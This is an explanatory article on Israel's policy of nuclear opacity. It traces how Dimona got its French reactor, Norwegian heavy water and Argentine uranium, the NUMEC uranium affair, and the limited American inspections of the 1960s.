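# Israel's nuclear opacity and allies' tolerance of undeclared capability

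## What is Israel's nuclear opacity?

Nearly every government and researcher that follows the matter believes Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. No Israeli government has ever confirmed or denied it. Israelis call this policy *amimut*, the Hebrew for opacity, and English-language writers often call it ambiguity. The historian Avner Cohen, in *Israel's NC3 Profile* (2019), a study of how the country commands its arsenal, counts Israel as the sixth state to acquire nuclear weapons. Of the nine states that now have them, it is the only one that has never acknowledged it. The United States, on which Israel depends for arms and diplomatic protection, has gone along with this policy since 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding. The United States would stop pressing Israel over its weapons, and Israel would keep them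 untested and undeclared.

Under nuclear opacity, Israel's leaders want outsiders to believe Israel has nuclear weapons, but without an official statement to react to. This differs from ordinary military secrecy, which aims to keep outsiders from knowing anything.

### How the policy works

Israel has carried out no nuclear test that other governments recognise, although a flash over the South Atlantic in September 1979 left a lasting suspicion that it had tested a weapon. This restraint matters because a test is a public event that instruments record and other governments have to answer. Well before 1998, for example, specialists strongly suspected India and Pakistan of having small arsenals. When the two countries tested that year, other states still revised their view of them and non-proliferation suffered a serious blow, according to an essay at E-International Relations.

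Instead of declaring whether Israel has nuclear weapons, Israeli leaders repeat that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Cohen traces this formula to the mid-1960s, when officials used it first in private and then in public. Israel had no weapon yet, so the statement was true on any reading. It has remained true only because Israeli governments take "introduce" to mean test or announce, while most listeners would take it to cover possession too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* describes this as Israel's own narrow definition, and American officials disputed it in private before the 1969 understanding. The formula also doesn't rule out using nuclear weapons first, as *Israeli nuclear*, from the Lebanese news site Libnanews, observes.

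Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu illustrated Israel's nuclear opacity on CNN in 2018. Asked for a yes or no on whether Israel had nuclear weapons, he replied that Israel had always said it would not be the first to introduce them and so had not introduced them. When the interviewer objected that this was no answer, Netanyahu said, "It's as good an answer as you're going to get." TRT World's *Israel should declare its nukes* reproduces the exchange.

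Other officials have been less disciplined. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, speaking to German television about Iran's ambitions, named Israel alongside the United States, France and Russia as if all four were nuclear powers. His spokespeople denied that he had confirmed anything. Surveys of the subject still include the remark, among them one summarised in Al-Ahed News' *’Israel’s’ Secret 90-Warhead Nuclear Arsenal Revealed*, though Al-Ahed is a Hezbollah outlet with a strong motive to emphasise it. In August 2022 the caretaker prime minister, Yair Lapid, alluded to Israel's "other capabilities". In *Has Lapid endorsed a new Israeli nuclear doctrine?*, Haselkorn (2022) wondered whether this was a slip of the tongue or a message to Israel's adversaries.

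The crudest case came in November 2023, during the war in Gaza, when a radio interviewer asked the heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, about dropping an atomic bomb on the territory and he answered that this was one possibility. Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings. Tunisie Focus' *Le SIPRT estime qu’Israël disposerait de 90 ogives nucléaires* reports that the remark was later explained as "metaphorical". The Washington Post's February 2024 opinion article *Israel has nukes its time to admit it* links to a report that an Israeli minister renewed the call in January.

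None of these remarks ended opacity, and they probably could not have. Foreign governments already believed what the speakers implied, and a stray comment does not commit a state to anything once its government disowns it.

Avner Cohen published his history *Israel and the Bomb* in 1998 without submitting it to Israel's military censor. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Avner Cohen's Interview*, recorded in 2018, he recalls being warned that the authorities might arrest him if he flew in to launch the Hebrew edition. He says they then interrogated him at length over several years but never indicted him. According to Cohen, officials feared that the whole policy of opacity would collapse if an Israeli could tell the story with impunity, but the policy survived the book's publication.

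The rules on public discussion have loosened somewhat since then. Israelis may write about the arsenal if they attribute what they write to foreign sources. In November 2026, ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* ("New circular structure at Dimona") relayed at length an American assessment of the country's weapons. The article attributed the details to the American authors and stated that the censor had approved them.

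Secrecy inside the state has gone deeper. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, kept nearly all of his ministers, his generals and the parliamentary overseers out of the programme, and much of the early money came from private fund-raising outside the budget. In 1966, Cohen writes, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol split the programme between a public Atomic Energy Commission and a classified body that ran the weapons work, both under the same director. A reform some time between 2007 and 2015 abolished the classified body. The commission's archives remain sealed. In an introduction for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Cohen writes that one former head told him of ordering staff to stop communicating in writing when war broke out in 1973. Much of what outsiders know about the inside of the programme therefore comes through Cohen, who interviewed more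 than 150 people for his first book and acknowledges how badly some of them remembered events.

Israel's arsenal can deter adversaries only if they believe it exists, so complete secrecy would defeat its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons* calls the arsenal a "public secret" and notes that declassified documents show the US government was convinced of its existence by 1975. The *Nuclear Notebook* (2022), a regular survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates that Israel has roughly 90 warheads, based on its likely stock of plutonium and the aircraft and missiles suitable for carrying them.

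That degree of belief is enough for what strategists call general deterrence, which means discouraging full-scale war. The essay at E-International Relations argues that a declaration would add little even against a nuclear-armed Iran, whose leaders already know what Israel has. A declaration would also make the arsenal harder for Arab governments to live with. The essay reports that in 2009 the Arab League resolved that its members would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if Israel ever declared its arsenal. They might not carry out that threat, but it gives some idea of how much Israel benefits from silence. The drawback is that Israel cannot say openly what would provoke a nuclear response, so an enemy in a crisis would have to guess.

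### Why Israel's founders wanted the weapon

Ben-Gurion was thinking about the bomb by 1948, when Israel was newly founded, poor, and about to take in more immigrants than it had inhabitants. Cohen puts the Holocaust first among Ben-Gurion's reasons. Ben-Gurion concluded from the killing of six million Jews within the previous decade that Jews must be able to threaten any future attacker with destruction. The prominence of Jewish scientists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the bomb, persuaded him that Israeli scientists could build one too.

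In military terms, Ben-Gurion's great fear was a coalition of Arab states strong enough to overwhelm the Israeli army, and Israel was too narrow for its army to retreat and recover from a first defeat. An ally might have compensated for these weaknesses, but no country had formally guaranteed Israel's security, and its leaders doubted that such a guarantee would hold. "I don't trust the guarantees of others," Shimon Peres, then the senior official at the defence ministry, told the French in 1956, according to TRT World, which mistakenly makes him prime minister at the time.

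Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, the leading advocates of a conventional army, drew the opposite conclusion from the same geography. They expected any Israeli nuclear monopoly to be temporary. Once an Arab state also had the bomb, they thought, Israel would be worse off, because a single weapon on Tel Aviv could destroy the country, while its enemies had enough land and people to survive a strike.

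Ben-Gurion brought the two camps together at a closed conference in 1962 and settled on a compromise. Work at the nuclear site would continue, but the army would stay conventional and Israel would remain committed to not introducing nuclear weapons. Cohen sees this compromise as the beginning of opacity, in which Israel would build the capability and never speak of it. The E-International Relations essay agrees that nobody designed the policy as a strategy, but emphasizes American pressure more.

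Neither camp's fears have come true. The monopoly that Allon and Galili expected to be brief has lasted more than half a century. The overwhelming coalition that the other camp feared never formed, and when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, it won with conventional forces alone. It is hard to establish whether the arsenal made Israel's enemies more cautious, since they also had its conventional strength to fear.

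### From reactor to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because over 99 per cent of it is uranium-238 and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. A state can raise the share of uranium-235 by enrichment, a demanding industrial process. It can instead make plutonium, another suitable material, in a reactor, as Israel did at the Negev Nuclear Research Center near the town of Dimona.

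When a uranium-235 nucleus splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons, which split other nuclei if something slows them down first. Ordinary water slows them but absorbs too many for natural uranium to keep the reaction going. Heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) instead of normal hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and its owner doesn't need an enrichment plant.

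Some of the neutrons hit uranium-238 instead. A nucleus that captures a neutron becomes neptunium-239 within minutes and plutonium-239 over the following days. Plutonium-239 is excellent bomb material. Operators who want plutonium for weapons remove the fuel early, because longer exposure builds up another form, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons can set off a bomb before it is fully compressed.

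At this stage the plutonium makes up perhaps a thousandth of the dangerously radioactive fuel. Operators extract it through reprocessing. Behind heavy shielding, they dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and use a solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste, then separate the two from each other. Metalworkers can then cast and machine the plutonium into the core of a weapon.

The quantities of plutonium involved are modest. A reactor of this kind typically makes about one gram a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 25-megawatt reactor, which a government can plausibly describe as a research reactor, would make around seven kilograms in 300 days of running. Figures in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile, *Israel*, imply about four kilograms per weapon. A reprocessing plant is much harder to explain away than the reactor. The one at Dimona was planned from the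 beginning and was, Cohen says, the most secret part of the site.

### What inspectors may look at

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to show that nobody is using nuclear material or equipment for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out most of them. What its inspectors may see depends on the kind of safeguards agreement.

Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors check only the items it names, typically a reactor that a foreign supplier sold on this condition, along with its fuel and any plutonium it makes. The buyer may run a second reactor that no inspector ever enters. A comprehensive agreement requires a state to declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it is, and open it to inspection. Even this can fail if the state lies about what it has, as Iraq did before 1991.

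Israel has only an item-specific safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA inspects a small American-supplied reactor at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv. Another edition of SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* records that the heavy-water reactor producing Israel's plutonium is outside IAEA safeguards.

### Why Israel breaks no treaty obligation

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made comprehensive safeguards a general duty for members without nuclear weapons. These members also promise never to acquire such weapons. In exchange, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and every member, including those with nuclear weapons, agrees to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

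The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and no other state ever can. According to Cohen, Israel assembled its first two or three improvised devices during the crisis that led to the war of June 1967, and exploded none of them. Israel could join today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal and admitting inspectors to Dimona. South Africa joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991, after dismantling its own bombs.

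Israel, like India and Pakistan, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, Israel's arsenal violates no NPT obligation. Iran did ratify the treaty, so its suspected weapons work raises a question of compliance that Israel's does not. *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* gives this as one reason Israel gets away with its arsenal, but adds that the contest is ultimately about the balance of power and has little to do with fairness.

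The Non-Proliferation Treaty affects Israel, which has not joined it, by restricting what members can supply. It forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons, and it requires safeguards on nuclear exports to states outside the five. Israel's reactor at Dimona is more than 20 years past its design life, and The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) reports that Israel may struggle to buy a replacement abroad because it is not a member.

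Israel has twice gone to war with Iran and bombed its nuclear sites. The first time was in the twelve-day conflict of June 2025. The second time, it attacked together with the United States, and JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) dates those attacks to February 2026.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | France agrees to help Israel build the complex at Dimona |
| 1962 | Ben-Gurion's closed conference keeps the army conventional and lets the nuclear work continue |
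| 1963 | The Dimona reactor starts up |
| 1967 | Israel assembles its first devices shortly before the June war |
| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; it enters into force in 1970 |
| 1969 | Nixon and Meir reach their unwritten understanding |
| 1979 | An American satellite detects a double flash over the South Atlantic |
| 1981 | Israel bombs a reactor in Iraq |
| 1986 | Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, describes the plant to a British newspaper |
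| 1995 | NPT members extend the treaty indefinitely and call for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2006 | Olmert appears to list Israel among the nuclear powers |
| 2007 | Israel bombs a reactor in Syria |
| 2023 | Eliyahu speaks of a nuclear strike on Gaza as a possibility |
| 2025 | Israel and Iran fight a twelve-day war in June |
| 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran in February; in May, 30 Democrats in Congress ask the State Department to end its silence on Israel's arsenal |

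## How did Dimona get its reactor, heavy water and uranium without effective controls?

When Israel began looking for a reactor in the mid-1950s, there was no NPT and the IAEA had not yet opened. Each supplier wrote its own conditions of sale and had to enforce them itself. Israel approached the United States first. In 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, asked for help with a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, recount that American officials would help only under stricter safeguards than Israel had accepted for research, because such a reactor could produce plutonium. Israel dropped the request. It later took the small, inspected American reactor at Soreq, which gave it a public nuclear project as cover for the secret one.

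Shimon Peres, who ran the search from the defence ministry, wanted a single foreign supplier to provide almost everything. He found one in France.

### France: the reactor and the reprocessing plant

In September 1956 the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor, without a reprocessing plant. That autumn France, Britain and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. After the crisis, French leaders were more determined to have their own bomb and were willing to help Israel get one. Over the next year Peres negotiated a much larger package that included a reactor on the scale of the plutonium-producing G-1 at Marcoule in southern France.

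French Prime Minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury approved the reactor and a reprocessing plant in a letter dated 30 September 1957. According to the Center for Israel Education, he signed it the next day, when parliament voted him out of office, and backdated it so that his approval would be valid. Shimon Peres signed the full agreements in October.

Those agreements restricted Dimona to peaceful use, but the French politicians behind them saw the deal as help towards an Israeli deterrent. The peaceful-use wording let France deny this. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, eventually admitted it to a British newspaper. "We considered we could give Israel the secrets provided they kept it to themselves," he said in the interview, which was relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *France Reportedly Gave Nuclear Data to Israel* (1986). He added that France had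 built the secret underground plutonium plant as well as the reactor.

French officials described firmer controls in public and to allies. Foreign Minister Maurice Couve de Murville told the Americans in December 1960 that France would supply Dimona's raw materials and receive any plutonium it produced. His government soon added that French inspectors would visit. But France's design for Dimona included a reprocessing plant, which Israel would not have needed if it were sending its spent fuel abroad.

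Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, inherited this bargain and tried to get out of it. France suspended the project in 1960, before the reactor was running. After several months of negotiation, the two governments reached a settlement, in November according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Israel promised not to make nuclear weapons and to announce the reactor, and France dropped its demand for outside inspection. The French government withdrew from the project but let French companies finish their existing contracts. This left uranium supply as the French government's only real leverage over Dimona.

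In the spring of 1963, the French Foreign Ministry held up uranium shipments to Israel and said they would resume only if Israel agreed to buy from France alone, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013). Israel refused. In January 1964, a French official estimated that Dimona could run for only a few weeks without new fuel.

Jean-Marie Soutou, a senior official at the ministry, explained the difficulty to a British diplomat that June. Israel had to return the spent fuel, and France kept "meticulous" records of what went in and came out. But the agreement was "loosely drafted" and did not stop Israel from loading uranium from another country. France thought that doing so violated the spirit of the agreement. It had already bought up uranium in Gabon, a former colony, to keep it from Israel, but could not do that everywhere.

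### Norway and Britain: the heavy water

The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro was the only available producer of heavy water outside the United States. Bergmann wanted 20 tons, cheaply and if possible without safeguards. Norsk Hydro was willing to supply it but backed out because it feared losing Arab customers for its fertiliser, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*. Noratom, a new company with state backing, took over the sale. It bought back 20 tons that Britain had purchased from Norway for its weapons programme but no longer needed. The water went from a British port to Israel in two ten-ton shipments, without returning to Norway.

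The detour spared Noratom from having to ask for a Norwegian export licence. It also let British officials say that safeguards were Norway's responsibility, since on paper Britain was only selling the water back, as Dawn's *How Britain gave Israel the nuclear bomb* reports. One civil servant wrote, "It would be somewhat overzealous for us to insist on safeguards," according to The Washington Times (2005). Ministers apparently knew nothing of the deal, and the main motive seems to have been recovering £1.5 million for unwanted stock. Donald Cape of the Foreign Office wrote that he "would prefer not to mention this to the Americans", according to the documents behind JTA's *Reports of 1950s Israeli nuke deal prove tricky for British government*. Britain blocked a second Israeli order in 1961, after the press had exposed Dimona.

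The Norwegian Foreign Ministry insisted on conditions, and in the agreement of 25 February 1959 Israel pledged to use the water peacefully and let Norway inspect it. The pledge extended to any plutonium Israel made with the water, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A Heavy Water Whitewash*. Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute and a friend of Bergmann's, was more relaxed about controls. He had told Noratom in 1957 that the customer was building a 40-megawatt "production reactor", the usual term for a reactor that makes plutonium.

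Norway appears to have inspected the heavy water once, in April 1961, before the Israelis put it into the reactor's tank. At that stage an inspector could confirm little more than that the water was there. Norway did not go back, even after Dimona started up in 1963. It had reasons not to look, since disclosure of the sale would have embarrassed a government that presented itself as an honest broker in the Middle East and hurt Norwegian business there. Because the agreement was secret, no newspaper or member of parliament could ask whether Norway was enforcing it.

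That changed in November 1986, when the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, publicised Norway's right to inspect. The group's director, who led the campaign, wrote the fullest account of the dispute that followed, the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, and he gives the campaign most of the credit. Norway asked Israel in February 1987 to admit the IAEA. Israel refused, arguing that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from other stocks and that the agency was biased against it. Norway then said it would insist on its own contractual right, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported in October. Norway sent a technical team, but Israel did not let it inspect anything.

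In 1988 Israel offered to show Norwegian officials about nine tons of heavy water at a site other than Dimona, without access to plutonium. An Israeli delegation initialled a compromise along these lines in Norway, but Kåre Willoch, the chairman of the parliament's foreign relations committee, opposed it, and it collapsed.

In April 1990, Israel finally agreed to sell Norway back 10.5 of the 21 tons of heavy water it had received, a total that included a ton shipped in 1970. Israel said operating losses accounted for the rest, but the Wisconsin Project calculated that it still had about 18.5 tons and was keeping eight. The buy-back ended Norway's right to inspect, and Norway never examined any of the plutonium that Dimona had made in more than 25 years. Norway did stop exporting heavy water altogether.

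The United States had also sold Israel 3.9 tons of heavy water with a peaceful-use pledge and inspection rights, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters*. During the Norwegian dispute, American officials said they were satisfied with how Israel was holding this water. They supported Norway "in principle" but stayed out of the dispute.

### Argentina: the uranium

Heavy water lasts for years, so its seller has little leverage once the buyer has filled the reactor. A uranium seller has more, because operators have to keep replacing the fuel. Jacob Koop, a Canadian intelligence analyst, estimated in March 1964 that Israel would need 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year for a steady supply of weapons-grade plutonium. Israel had tried extracting uranium from its own phosphate deposits and found it too expensive.

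Argentina filled the gap that France had left. It had already sold Israel ten tons of yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) in 1962. In 1963 it authorised the sale of 100 tons more over three years, which Koop estimated would provide enough fuel for perhaps four or five years. The only condition was that Israel use it peacefully. Admiral Oscar Quihillalt, who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, told American diplomats that the contracts did not require reports or inspections. He considered safeguards on natural uranium impractical, and pointed out that other countries sold it without them.

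Canadian intelligence learned of the sale in the spring of 1964 and told Britain. Alan Goodison of the British Foreign Office wrote in April that "Israel now has virtually unlimited supplies of uranium free of safeguards." The Canadians hesitated to tell the Americans, who had refused to share the results of their recent visit to Dimona. The Americans were sceptical when they heard of the sale, and by July the Canadians themselves doubted their sources. The American embassy in Buenos Aires confirmed the sale in September.

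The West may have missed its best chance to interfere because of these delays. Soutou had said in June that France would treat any further Israeli purchase of foreign uranium as a breach of its agreement with Israel and would refuse more help. British officials considered telling him about Argentina, then shelved the idea when the Canadian report came into doubt. It is unclear whether anyone ever told the French. One British intelligence official doubted that losing French help would do more than delay Israel.

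The United States protested to Argentina that unsafeguarded sales were a "most serious breach" of a decade of Western efforts. Quihillalt promised safeguards on future exports, but Argentina's formal reply contained no such promise. The Americans also did not learn what had become of the yellowcake. During their 1966 visit to Dimona, they were told that such questions were for "higher officials". Foreign Minister Abba Eban said he would find out, but no answer has surfaced in the archives. Washington, London and Ottawa kept the affair secret.

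### The missing uranium in Pennsylvania

Israel may also have obtained highly enriched uranium, which can be used directly in a bomb, from the United States. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) leased such uranium from the government and made it into reactor fuel at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. After an inventory in 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known processing losses could explain a little under half of this, which left about 94 kilograms unexplained.

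Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, argue that Israel took bomb-grade uranium from the company NUMEC. NUMEC lost an unusually large share of the uranium it handled. Its president, Zalman Shapiro, had close ties to Israeli officials, and it regularly sent nuclear shipments to Israel that the US Atomic Energy Commission did not check at the time. In September 1968 four Israelis with intelligence backgrounds visited the plant. One was Rafi Eitan, who Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, says also organised the diversion of 200 tons of yellowcake from Europe to Israel that year. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of the uranium onto a truck, with papers for a ship to Israel. He gave this account 15 years after the event, and after his employer had fired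 him.

The most important evidence comes from environmental samples that the CIA reportedly collected near Dimona in 1968. Mattson believes they contained uranium enriched to 97.7 per cent. Only one American plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio, produced uranium at that level. All of that uranium went into fuel for naval reactors, and NUMEC made some of the fuel. In 1976 Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, told nuclear regulators that the agency believed the missing uranium was in Israel.

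Investigators found no proof of a theft. According to a press report in the CIA's declassified files, the AEC checked 59 NUMEC shipments and found one discrepancy, in a delivery to West Germany. It also interviewed 37 people and found no evidence of a diversion. These checks were limited because the AEC could not independently verify where exported uranium ended up and relied on the honesty of shippers and receivers, Courthouse News reports. NUMEC attributed the loss to processing. Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged him.

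The samples are open to dispute too. The United States had lawfully sold Israel highly enriched uranium for Soreq, and Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, mentioned this as a possible source in a 1978 memorandum. Mattson answers that the Soreq fuel was only 93 per cent enriched. That is a good answer if the 97.7 per cent figure is right, but the CIA has never released the laboratory results, and the public knows of them only through people who attended briefings. Even a confirmed match would not show how much uranium had reached Israel. CIA officials called diversion likely but conceded that they had no hard evidence. That still seems a fair assessment, and only the sample data could do much to change it.

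The evidence of lax control is stronger than the evidence of theft. The AEC was responsible for the uranium, but its staff told the commissioners in 1966 that its accounting system relied on honesty and might miss a deliberate diversion. Companies had to pay for material they lost, and NUMEC did. Gilinsky and Mattson say the AEC feared that publicity would expose its poor control over private firms, so it persuaded the FBI not to investigate.

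### What later export rules changed

Since 1970, Article III.2 of the NPT has required members to place safeguards on exports of nuclear material and of equipment specially designed to produce or process it. In 1974, a committee of suppliers published a list of the items covered, which included heavy water.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water, both of which it had promised to use peacefully. The main exporters, including France, which did not join the NPT until 1992, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, call for restraint in selling reprocessing plants and for controls on resale. Since 1992 they have also required most buyers to accept comprehensive safeguards, so a country with a secret reactor should not be able to buy an inspected one.

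| Gap in Dimona's supply | Later rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina sold uranium on a bare promise of peaceful use | Article III.2 requires safeguards on exported uranium | It binds only NPT members; Argentina joined in 1995 |
| France's agreement did not cover fuel from other countries | IAEA safeguards on a supplied reactor cover all of its fuel | A state can still build a reactor of its own |
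| Britain left heavy-water safeguards to Norway, which inspected once | Exports of heavy water require IAEA safeguards | The rule does not reach water already delivered |
| France helped build a reprocessing plant | The suppliers' guidelines call for restraint and comprehensive safeguards | The guidelines are voluntary, and the group exempted India in 2008 |
| The AEC's accounting at NUMEC presumed honesty | Neither export rule deals with theft | Prevention depends on the security of each plant |

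The new rules did not affect Dimona, which already had its reactor, heavy water and reprocessing plant. They also still relied on exporters to find out where their goods went. According to the Wisconsin Project, India smuggled in 15.2 tons of Norwegian heavy water through Germany and Switzerland in 1983 and 12.5 tons through Romania in 1986, all of it for uninspected reactors.

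## Why did American inspections of Dimona find no weapons programme?

Between 1961 and 1969 the United States sent scientists to Dimona eight times to check what the suppliers had not. No treaty gave the scientists a right to inspect the site, so they went as Israel's guests. Up to 1967, every team reported finding no sign of a weapons programme. By the 1967 visit, Israel had finished its underground reprocessing plant and was weeks away from assembling its first devices.

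### How Washington found the site

American diplomats in Tel Aviv first heard about Dimona in the summer of 1960 from an American company official (Cohen and Burr, 2015). Israeli officials told the embassy that the site was a textile plant, and later that it was a "metallurgical research installation". For both cover stories, the journalist Walter Pincus (2015) cites a March 1964 memo to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser.

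Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear physicist advising Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, concluded from conversations with Israeli scientists that they had a large secret project besides the small reactor at Soreq. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls his information the final "proof". Gomberg told the American ambassador, Ogden Reid. Intelligence officers questioned him when he returned to Washington.

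On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, an American interagency body, reported that Israel was building a large reactor and a "plutonium separation plant" (a reprocessing plant) near Beersheba. The National Security Archive published the report in December 2024. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report of the period to state outright that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was for weapons.

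Six days later the CIA issued a more cautious estimate. It listed research and electricity as possible purposes, and judged that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". Later American estimates omitted the separation plant, and until at least 1967 analysts assumed that Israel had not yet decided to build one. Nobody has explained why, although Cohen and Burr (2025) suggest in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* that only a few officials may have known of the first report. According to the Institute for Palestine Studies, officials who reviewed the late discovery of Dimona had already found a similar problem, blaming poor communication and analysis rather than a lack of evidence.

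Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament on 21 December that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. When Reid asked whether Israel planned to build nuclear weapons, he answered "Absolutely not", according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*. Angry at being questioned, he told Reid that Israel was not an American satellite. In January 1961 he agreed that American scientists could visit, provided nothing leaked.

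### Two visits and an ultimatum

Ulysses Staebler and J. W. Croach of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) visited Dimona on 20 May 1961. The site's director, Manes Pratt, told them that Israel was gaining experience for a future nuclear power industry, and they left satisfied that he had hidden nothing. Ben-Gurion gave President John F. Kennedy the same explanation in New York at the end of the month, though he qualified it by adding, "But we will see what will happen in the Middle East."

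The next visit took place in September 1962, after months of American requests. Staebler and a colleague, Thomas Haycock, had been inspecting Soreq when their hosts offered them a sightseeing trip to the Dead Sea. On the drive back, the hosts mentioned that Dimona was nearby. An engineer showed them around for 40 minutes. *Kennedy, Ben-Gurion and Dimona* (Cohen and Burr, 2019) reports that they did not enter some of the buildings and were unsure whether they were guests or inspectors. American officials later called the visit a "fiasco", but within weeks of the visit the State Department was telling other governments that Dimona was peaceful.

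In January 1963 intelligence analysts warned Kennedy that the reactor could soon make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. On 2 April Ambassador Walworth Barbour asked Ben-Gurion to accept two visits a year with full access, and Kennedy questioned Shimon Peres at the White House. Peres improvised a promise that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons, adding that "certainly we will not be the first". This was an early version of the "introduce" formula. One of Kennedy's advisers took it to mean that Israel would do nothing in the nuclear field unless its neighbours did.

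The National Security Archive (2019) has published the letters that followed. Ben-Gurion tried to change the subject. Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just announced a military union to liberate Palestine. He wrote of another Holocaust and asked for a joint American and Soviet guarantee of the region's borders. When Kennedy declined, Ben-Gurion asked for an American guarantee and arms. In his letter he compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to Hitler, and a senior Israeli diplomat advised him not to send it because it "looks sick". Kennedy would not trade a guarantee for access to Dimona. He thought openly favouring Israel would damage relations with the Arab states.

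In May Kennedy warned that American support for Israel would be at serious risk if Washington could not get "reliable information" about Dimona. He repeated the warning in June and called for a visit that summer, another in June 1964, and one every six months from then on. The State Department had a technical reason for the six-month interval. Operators of a research reactor would unload its fuel about every two years, but operators seeking as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible would do so about every six months, so annual inspections could miss an entire cycle.

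Ben-Gurion resigned on 16 June, before Barbour could deliver the letter. He cited personal reasons, and his colleagues disagreed about whether Kennedy's pressure had contributed. Barbour gave almost the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July. Eshkol's advisers read it as an ultimatum, and one senior official feared that Kennedy would send airborne troops to Dimona. While considering his reply, Eshkol asked Barbour how Washington would react if Israel one day proposed to consult it before starting a weapons programme, but Barbour had no answer.

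On 19 August Eshkol agreed in principle to regular visits, but he put off the first until late 1963 and did not promise two a year. George Ball, a senior State Department official, advised Kennedy to reply as if Eshkol had conceded more than he had. Kennedy ignored the difference in his reply, and by late 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was reminding Eshkol of six-monthly visits that Eshkol had never accepted.

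### What the inspectors saw

The annual visits began on 18 January 1964, when Staebler and two other experts spent about 11 hours at Dimona. They believed they had seen every significant facility. Their hosts said the reactor had started up on 26 December 1963, but the Hebrew website of Israel's atomic energy commission now gives the date as July 1963. If the website is right, the reactor had already been running for half a year. Kennedy had asked for a visit before start-up because parts of the reactor would be inaccessible afterwards.

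Eshkol then asked Johnson to postpone the next visit until after Israel's election in November 1965. American experts calculated that two years without a visit would give Israel time to build a reprocessing plant and produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium. Washington insisted on going sooner and asked for at least two days on site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused these terms because the visitors had to be "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'". According to *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021), the Johnson administration did not press him.

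The inspectors' account of their January 1965 visit, which Brown (1965) forwarded to Congress for the AEC, shows what an inspection of Dimona was like. The team asked to begin on Friday afternoon, but their escort objected that too many people would still be working there, so they went on Saturday. Staff took away their cameras. The schedule left out the uranium metal plant and the fuel plant, so the inspectors added both and cut lunch from 90 minutes to 30. When they asked about uranium from abroad, the hosts said the question was "outside the scope of this visit". The hosts also discouraged them from staying into the evening, and they left without seeing every building. They still concluded that they had a satisfactory basis for judging the site, and saw no near-term possibility of a weapons programme.

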